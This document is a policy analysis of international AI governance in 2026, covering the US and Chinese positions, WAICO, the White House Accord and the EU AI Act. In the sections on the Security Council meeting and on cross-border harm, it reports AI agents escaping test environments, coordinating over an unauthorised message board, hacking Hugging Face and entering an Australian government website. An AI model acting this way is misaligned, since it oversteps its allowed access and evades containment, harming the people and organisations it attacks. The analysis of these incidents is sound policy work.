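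CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit in its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The group prefers prohibitions. Its director initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026). More than 200 prominent people, including staff and founders of major AI companies, used that call to ask governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Even the full September Call would fall short of what CeSIA's director asked for, because a capability threshold, as Støre and Stubb use the term, only brings states to a meeting rather than forbidding something, as a red line does.

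Supporters reply that public commitments create expectations. Støre said that controlling the risk requires political action and clear expectations that technology companies take responsibility. After Paris, a journalist or an employee can ask a company whether it has built the shutdown mechanism it promised for internal use, and a parliament can copy the wording into law. This is a gain, but mainly for promises that are specific enough to check. The two qualifiers in the promise on outside evaluation make it too vague to check, unlike the promise on shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA's criticism is therefore right about enforcement and risk limits, although the declaration gives governments some wording they can use in a stricter text.

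### Follow-up to December 2026

The Call gained supporters quickly. Støre and Stubb met in Oslo on 8 October to discuss next steps, and Støre said more than 30 countries had joined, according to Demokraatti's *Stubb* (2026). Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) reported on 2 November that Norway was urging the EU to concentrate on concrete results in AI.

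At a ministerial meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November, Micaelsen announced that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) adds that Norway will use the year to follow up the Call. The region's ministers also adopted a joint statement that they had become too reliant on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure.

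A regional chairmanship gives Norway no authority over frontier developers. It could still lead to shared testing staff, a common format for incident reports or joint conditions for buying AI, all of which the Call's request to governments would support. Eight small countries buying together are more likely to get access for evaluators than any one of them alone. But the dependence the ministers complain about limits the countries' bargaining power, since they cannot easily refuse to buy from companies that run their critical services.

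Norway is also examining the risks at home. On 13 November the government announced a fast-working expert group on what AI means for the country's basic security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Its subjects include biological weapons and AI that escapes control (Jørgenrud, *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen*, 2026). The group has eight members under Olav Lysne, a researcher at SimulaMet and professor at OsloMet, and must deliver its recommendations by 1 March 2027 (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). The government plans a new national AI strategy, so the group's work could help Norway decide more precisely which capabilities should count as thresholds.

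Britain's coming G20 presidency may offer the next chance to involve the leading powers, since the G20, unlike the Nordic-Baltic group, includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. Britain had not signed the Call at the time, but it did sign the Paris Declaration.

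## The United States and China on who should set the rules

International rules for frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China, but the two governments disagree about who should write them. The American government wants each country to make its own rules, preferably while using American technology. The Chinese government wants countries to agree on rules at the UN, where most members are developing countries.

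### The American refusal of global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American position at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, saying "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the UN transcript. He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation, encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also described "so-called existential risk" as one of several ideological fixations that hold back progress.

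The point about centralisation has some merit, since large companies cope with regulation more easily than small ones, but a few companies already dominate frontier AI without any global rules. Kratsios accepted safeguards for AI in national security, as long as they were the privacy and civil liberties protections in American law.

This was a new position. Under President Biden, the United States had led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. It had also convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on the subject in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) instead aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Its section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies criticizes burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct,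 and includes the G7 and the OECD among the bodies that have proposed frameworks for AI. The objection therefore extends to forums that include the United States and its allies but not China.

The administration offers other countries American products instead of common rules. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program to promote "full-stack" technology abroad, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A full stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

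Kratsios promoted the programme at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He advised countries to seek strategic autonomy and adopt AI quickly instead of trying to produce everything themselves. The American offer included a World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI, a volunteer corps to help them use it in public services, and a scheme to include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages. Kratsios also announced that the American standards agency would lead work on standards for AI agents.

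A country that accepts this offer can keep sensitive data within its borders and get good technology sooner than it could build its own. But it also depends on a supplier whose government can stop the sale. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before allowing them back. Tanner and colleagues cite an article by their co-author Cameron Kerry, who thought the embargo badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. The government may have had good security reasons, but a foreign ministry that had planned a service around either model would have had no say in the decision, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's idea of sovereignty.

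### What the White House accepted at home

On 23 September 2026, Kratsios again spoke against global governance at the Security Council. Six days later, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

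Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the Accord has four layers of controls and audits and that the signatories left open the possibility of a later law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

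Company law has long used similar layers. A bank has internal controls, a department that checks them, an outside auditor and a board that reads the results. These layers catch many kinds of carelessness and fraud, but an auditor mostly checks whether the bank followed its procedures, which may themselves be poor. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company ran all its tests on a model even if the tests missed the model's most dangerous ability.

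On 3 December the White House set deadlines. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards the auditors should apply. This does little harm if the audits begin after the standards are set. A bigger weakness is that each company hires its own auditors, although this is also normal in finance, where the law makes auditors liable for bad work.

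The Accord did not change the American position abroad. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

A government can consistently accept a safety measure at home and reject the same measure from an international body, because the disagreement is about who decides. Hardly any country would let the UN set its income tax rate, for example, though nearly every country has an income tax. The American government wants to keep the decision for itself partly because it can tighten or drop a voluntary accord within weeks, but would need other countries' consent to change a treaty. It also avoids having to admit foreign inspectors to laboratories that also work for the Pentagon. Most importantly, it avoids giving China any influence over American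 companies. The Action Plan treats such influence as a danger in itself.

The comparison with tax fails when the harm crosses borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public information (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026). Australia has no part in the Accord and has to rely on the American arrangements working.

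The United States also regulates AI more strictly than Trump's words suggest. An export control that takes two leading models off the market is robust regulation in the ordinary sense, although it is imposed by order and without published standards. The June executive order set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Tanner and colleagues. In August the White House also kept its voluntary testing framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune reported. Such secrecy gives other governments a reason to ask for the international rules that Washington opposes, because they cannot tell whether American oversight protects them.

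### China's case for the UN

China bases its position on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025. The Action Plan's principles include respect for national sovereignty, a focus on development, and safety and controllability. Most of its 13 points are about spreading and using AI, and cover areas such as infrastructure, data, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. One point covers safety governance, including risk assessment and emergency response, and another supports the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue.

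At the same Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke in September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said that AI must remain under human control and that the UN should play "a central role" in governing it. He opposed decoupling, artificial barriers to technology and stretching "the concept of national security" too far, all plain references to American export controls. He said China would also provide 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries.

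A year later Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and the laws of the market, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" and pressure on countries to take sides, which he said would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

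Both superpowers promise sovereignty to their customers. For China, sovereignty mainly means that no outside power should decide which AI a country may buy or how it governs AI at home. This definition appeals to governments that fear American export controls, and it protects China's control over what chatbots may say about politics. Buying Chinese systems would not necessarily make countries less dependent, although it helps that many Chinese companies publish open models.

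The United States and China both set safety rules for their own companies without asking the UN, but they differ over whether there should also be international rules. Reuters contrasts Trump's view that America needs no new AI-specific regulations with Chinese rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. According to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), the Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, with a revised classification of risks and recommendations on technical countermeasures.

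*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the report for the World Internet Conference that leading Chinese experts helped write, makes the best case for such a layer. Zeng and colleagues argue that data, models and their effects cross borders, so no country can escape the risks or contain them with its own rules. They also argue that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them, and make governments less willing to cooperate on safety. The first argument is strong, but the second is hard to test because nobody knows how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls.

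### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. The signatories include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is based in Shanghai. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but the aims Xinhua lists do not include testing models or inspecting developers.

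*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, so WAICO has a firmer legal basis than the AI summits or the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In September Fu spoke of WAICO as an existing body and invited more countries to join. Its influence will depend on what it does for its members and on whether important AI powers other than China take part.

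Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports a speech in which Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". Both descriptions can be right, because WAICO would support the UN's work if it trained officials and shared software, but could compete with the UN and the Western-led standards bodies if it wrote technical standards for its members.

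### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

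The draft fits badly with China's speeches. Three weeks earlier, Fu had defended every country's right to choose its AI, but that right means little if the seller's government withholds the product. China could reply that its list is narrow, that the open-source exemption protects most poorer users, and that a state may guard against misuse. These are fair points, but American officials could say much the same about their own controls on chips. The draft therefore weakens China's claim that export controls on AI are wrong in principle, though China can still make the more modest claim that American controls go too far.

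There is also a safety case for restricting models that foreign customers run on their own computers, outside the developer's control. The draft covers roughly these models, but it exempts published ones, which makes it a weaker safety measure.

### How they behaved at the same meetings

In 2024 the two governments supported each other's AI resolutions at the General Assembly. The United States led resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March, and China co-sponsored it. In July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese text on capacity-building, by consensus and with American support, as the Associated Press reported. It called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which the United States could read as a general wish even though China could use the wording against export controls. Pakistan's defence minister later called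 the Chinese resolution the first multilaterally agreed blueprint for AI capacity-building.

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel by consensus in 2025, but in February 2026 the appointment of its 40 members went to a recorded vote. It passed by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press. The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The Panel's terms do not allow it to make or recommend rules, so the United States was refusing to let the UN organise even an official account of the evidence. A government that fears "centralized control" may worry that an agreed account of the risks will lead to demands for rules. This has happened in climate policy, though the evidence there justified many of the demands.

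In the summer of 2026, each government put its effort into forums that it leads. The United States took part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Two weeks earlier, the State Department had hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Tanner and colleagues describe both events and the Chinese ones that followed.

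A Chinese state research academy launched an initiative for sharing model evaluations and benchmarks during the Geneva week. WAICO was then founded in Shanghai on the eve of the World AI Conference. At the conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for cooperation that includes security governance.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | United States | China |
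| Founding text | Non-binding declaration, December 2025 | Signed agreement, July 2026 |
| Members | 24 signatories after the June 2026 summit | 29 founding members |
| Main subject | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Cooperation on AI and its governance |
| Source | Tanner and colleagues | Xinhua |

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. A government can evidently take supply deals from one power and join the other's organisation, and a medium-sized country gains bargaining power by doing so. Doing both becomes harder if the two groups adopt incompatible technical standards, which is the danger Fu described.

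### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

France called the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Days earlier, the Scientific Panel had described how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models.

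Kratsios said that the rapid development of frontier technology was no reason to pause, as 谭 and a colleague reported for Xinhua. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was slightly softer than his total rejection a year earlier, because it accepted dialogue itself. Fu wanted development and security to have equal weight, with better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also wanted countries to align their rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global framework with broad support.

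Allies of the United States and China did not always share their positions. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. On the choice of venue, France was closer to China than to the United States. Russia, a founding member of WAICO, said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. That is close to the American view, although Russia also insisted on consensus-based talks between governments.

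Kratsios also differed from the heads of American companies who addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with a way for states to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents do.

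The heads of two leading American developers are asking for global standards, which makes it awkward for the US government to say that such standards would damage its industry, although companies may ask for standards that suit them. None of the four outside speakers Xinhua named came from a Chinese developer, although Zhang had reported that representatives of DeepSeek and Moonshot would brief the meeting. The Council therefore heard much more about what American developers would accept than about what Chinese developers would.

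### Talks between the two governments

The two governments were also negotiating directly while they argued at the UN. American and Chinese teams discussed AI before Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua reported on 21 September (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the same round of talks, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

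Each side published its own version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, so the difference in names matters little. Neither version defines an incident, which is a serious omission because an AI agent that enters a foreign hospital's network may look like an accident to its developer and an attack to the hospital.

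On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Pre-deployment testing was also the first request in the September Call. The United States is thus willing to discuss with China, its main rival, questions that it will not let a UN body decide. As of 17 November the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

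Even a modest channel between the two governments could prevent retaliation. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel's value would depend on trust, since a government could also use it to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Such a lie would be harder to sustain if the two sides agreed on what counts as an incident and had to hand over technical records.

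### Would global rules slow the safest developers?

American officials often suggest that international rules would hold back responsible companies and help their less careful rivals. This argument holds only if the companies that obey the rules are safer than those that do not. Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that American companies hold their AI systems to the highest commercial standards. That is hard to accept without evidence, because the best-known break-ins of 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers. The break-ins do not prove that Chinese developers are safer, because American companies disclosed some of their own incidents and a company that discloses nothing can look safe when it is not.

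The rules would also have to slow developers down. Serious tests for dangerous capabilities would, because they take time and skilled people, but a common form for reporting incidents would take very little effort. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would not slow down any honest developer. The American government itself accepts some delay, since its voluntary scheme gives it up to 30 days with a model before release.

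Delangue gave the Council a better example of how safety measures can backfire. According to Reuters, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. The case shows that whoever writes safety rules should make exceptions for people who defend computer networks. It does not count against global rules in particular, because the restrictions on the American models did not come from the UN or a treaty.

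Most importantly, the argument assumes that rivals would escape the rules. National or European rules would leave a Chinese laboratory free to carry on, but a global rule would apply to it too. The American objection must therefore be that China would sign and then cheat, or that nobody could tell if it did. This is a serious worry because verification would be hard. It is a reason to require verification before any burdensome limit, as Amodei asked the Council to do, but not a reason to reject rules whose breach would be easy to see or would bring little advantage.

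Finally, the argument holds only if the American lead makes the world safer. It could, if the leading companies used the time to solve safety problems before others reached the same capabilities. If they spend it building stronger models as fast as they can, their lead protects American power and income, which are legitimate national interests but different from safety. The argument is fairly strong against a burdensome treaty that nobody can verify, but weak against the common measurements and incident reports that Altman and others requested.

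### Does a legitimate body have to include everyone?

China argues that because AI affects every country, every country should have a say in governing it. Guterres made the same point in Shanghai when he said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern the technology and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". AI does affect every country, as the Australian case shows, and it is fair that people should have some say in rules that will bind them.

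Some arrangements do not need every country to take part. The United States and China can agree to warn each other of incidents without permission from Senegal or Norway, because the agreement binds only the two of them. Several countries can also test models together and publish the results. Universal membership matters most when a group wants to impose duties on outsiders or decide which of them may have a technology. The United States and China each make the latter kind of decision on their own when they issue export licences.

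Giving every government a seat also does not give everyone affected a say. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Respondents are not a representative sample of the public, but the difference suggests that a body made up only of governments could neglect what many respondents wanted most. Altman told the Council that democratic processes and accountable governments should shape the most important decisions. By that standard, an autocracy's vote adds less legitimacy than a democracy's, even though the two count equally.

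China does not follow the strict version of its own argument. WAICO has 29 founding members, while the UN has 193 member states. Ma also called the Security Council's role in AI governance "indispensable", although the Council has 15 members and gives China a veto. At the same meeting, Russia doubted that the Council was the right place, partly because it thought Western states had too many seats. China can reasonably reply that WAICO is open to any country and supplements the UN, but Finland and Norway can say the same of their Call, and the Paris signatories can say it of their declaration.

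The remaining, more limited claim is that a small group should not make rules for everybody and present them as finished. This is persuasive, and it applies to Washington and Beijing together as much as to either alone. If the two powers decide what counts as a serious AI incident, most other countries will have to accept their definition. A channel connecting only the two capitals also would not have warned Australia in June.

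## Binding rules or voluntary commitments

A commitment is binding if breaking it has legal consequences, which differ between laws and treaties. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can fine a company or make it withdraw a model. A government that breaks a treaty is accountable to the other governments that joined, but a treaty usually affects companies only after governments write its duties into national law. When a company breaks a voluntary promise, customers, journalists and its own staff may complain, but the company may choose to ignore them.

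Governments do not always want the same kind of commitment at home and abroad. South Korea has an AI law with fines but proposes only cooperation with other countries. Turkey wants a UN treaty but has not signed the one broad AI treaty already open to it.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act classifies AI systems by what people use them for, and general-purpose models by what they can do. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, reading people's emotions at work or school, and indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit or public benefits, are legal under certain conditions. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible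 and show, before selling them, that they have met these requirements.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This list is close to the narrow definition of AI safety from Bletchley, though the EU also includes threats to fundamental rights.

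The duties start at different times. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the changes that the EU made in July 2026:

| Date | What applies from then | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models | European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must say they are AI; deepfakes need labels; the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | European Commission |
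| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; older image and text generators must mark their output | European Commission |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, exams and benefits | European Commission |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | European Commission |

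The rules for high-risk uses were originally due on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that the law postponing them took effect only six days earlier, on 27 July. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

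People who depend on a public office may have to wait much longer than the 16-month postponement for the rules to apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that high-risk systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if they were in use before the rules start. A welfare office that buys a faulty system in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before these rules apply to it. A bank or private employer doesn't have to make an existing system comply unless the system's design changes significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding software that works, but it also rewards them for buying early and delaying improvements.

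Enforcement is further along for the most advanced models. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing and require safeguards, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also have a model withdrawn or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers only if those are not enough. It is still in a much stronger position than Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies' goodwill.

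The EU also uses voluntary commitments within this binding system. It has no official standards for general-purpose models, so most developers of the most advanced ones follow a code of practice instead. A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must still convince the AI Office that it manages its risks. The code describes how to meet this legal duty and is easier to update than the law as models change.

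The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use what their systems produce. It does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. That exemption matters because the best-known break-ins of 2026 began during tests. Lawyers could dispute whether a test that reaches the internet by accident takes place in real-world conditions.

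### How the EU promotes its approach

Much of the EU's influence comes from the size of its market, since a developer in California or Shenzhen has to follow the Act to sell there. EU officials also argue for the approach directly. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital policy department, represented the EU at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), argues that innovation needs adoption and that there is "no adoption without trust". The EU also warned governments in Geneva of a "race to the bottom" in which companies pursue technical advances regardless of the consequences.

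The claim about trust is too strong, because hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before any part of the AI Act applied. It is more convincing for hospitals, banks and ministries, which have to answer for mistakes and may wait to adopt a product until someone has checked it. In Geneva, the EU mainly asked for "a shared commitment to the principle" that technology must serve all of humanity, which is a much weaker request than asking other governments to copy its law.

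### The Council of Europe convention

The EU has also ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must ensure that AI is used in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, this means people must be able to learn enough about an AI-assisted decision to challenge it, complain to an authority and know when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must also assess risks repeatedly and be able to ban particular uses.

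The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each party chooses how to apply it to other companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU declared that it would do so through the AI Act, so its ratification adds few new duties for European businesses.

Governments do not have to apply the convention when they protect national security, although they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. A security service could therefore use AI for surveillance without following the convention's rules on transparency or complaints. The convention also excludes defence, and it covers research and development only if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

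A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined, will make recommendations and monitor how those governments carry out the convention. It cannot impose fines, so although the convention is legally binding, the other parties will have few ways to put pressure on a government that ignores it.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is also not yet in force, because in late October 2026 it still needed four ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU took 20 months to ratify after signing, even though the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, so the three member-state ratifications will probably come from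 the 15 non-EU European states that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Ratification by Iceland, Liechtenstein, San Marino and one more signatory would be enough to bring the treaty into force, but few frontier developers are based in such small countries. Ratification by Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would make much more difference. The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify it while its government opposes international rules for AI.

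### Turkey's proposal and the missing human rights

On 22 September 2026 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told the UN General Assembly that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Every UN member could help write such a treaty. Turkey belongs to the Council of Europe, whose members drafted the existing AI convention, but has not signed that convention. Erdoğan may want a treaty with more members or different contents.

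*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns in EJIL: Talk!, examined what governments said at the first Global Dialogue. It concluded that they are divided over whether AI governance should start from human rights at all. It found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the G77 and China. Statements by Turkey, Japan and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building also did not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to AI based on human rights law.

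Such omissions are weak evidence of any one country's position. Uruguay left out human rights when speaking for the G77 but included them when speaking for itself. Japan did not mention them in Geneva, but it has signed the Council of Europe convention, which is largely about them. The G77's omission matters more for a UN convention because its members would be a large majority in the negotiations.

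The scholars thought that access to technology, and the ability to set conditions on it, was the subject most likely to produce real commitments. A treaty on that subject alone might give a government a claim to computing power without giving its people a right to an explanation when AI refuses them a benefit. The scholars also found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI as a threat to peace or security, partly because the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI.

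A UN treaty on AI would take years. The General Assembly decided in December 2019 to negotiate a convention on cybercrime and adopted it five years later. The convention then needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. The UN Secretary-General's proposed framework for managing AI risks would avoid this delay because it would not be a treaty.

### Governments that prefer lighter commitments

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke on the same day as Erdoğan but pointed to existing rules from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023. The process produced principles and an 11-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers who follow the code test models before and after release, publish the models' limitations, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Takaichi also said Japan intends to host an AI summit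 "at the earliest opportunity".

The OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code since February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Customers and officials can then compare companies' methods. But the OECD does not audit the answers, so a company can describe a careful procedure and not follow it. Japan is similarly lenient with companies at home, where its 2025 AI law has no penalties for them.

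Singapore puts more weight on testing. In 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a voluntary set of tests and software that companies can use to check a system against principles such as fairness and robustness. In 2025 it also paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testers. The tests cover the finished product, such as a hospital's chatbot, where many faults first appear. However, a company can usually still sell a product that tests badly. Singapore does pass binding laws against specific harms, including a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates.

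South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, and must manage the risks of systems used in areas such as health care, hiring and loans. Developers of very large models have extra safety duties. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A large developer could lose far more than the maximum fine from bad publicity over a broken voluntary commitment.

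Abroad, South Korea talks mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. President Lee Jae Myung told the General Assembly that he wanted a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which AI improves health care, social security, work, housing and culture. He also proposed a Global AI Hub so that "no country or individual is excluded" from AI's basic benefits. The hub could help countries learn to test AI, but Lee presented it as a matter of access. South Korea has more experience than most countries in writing an AI law, and could usefully share that experience.

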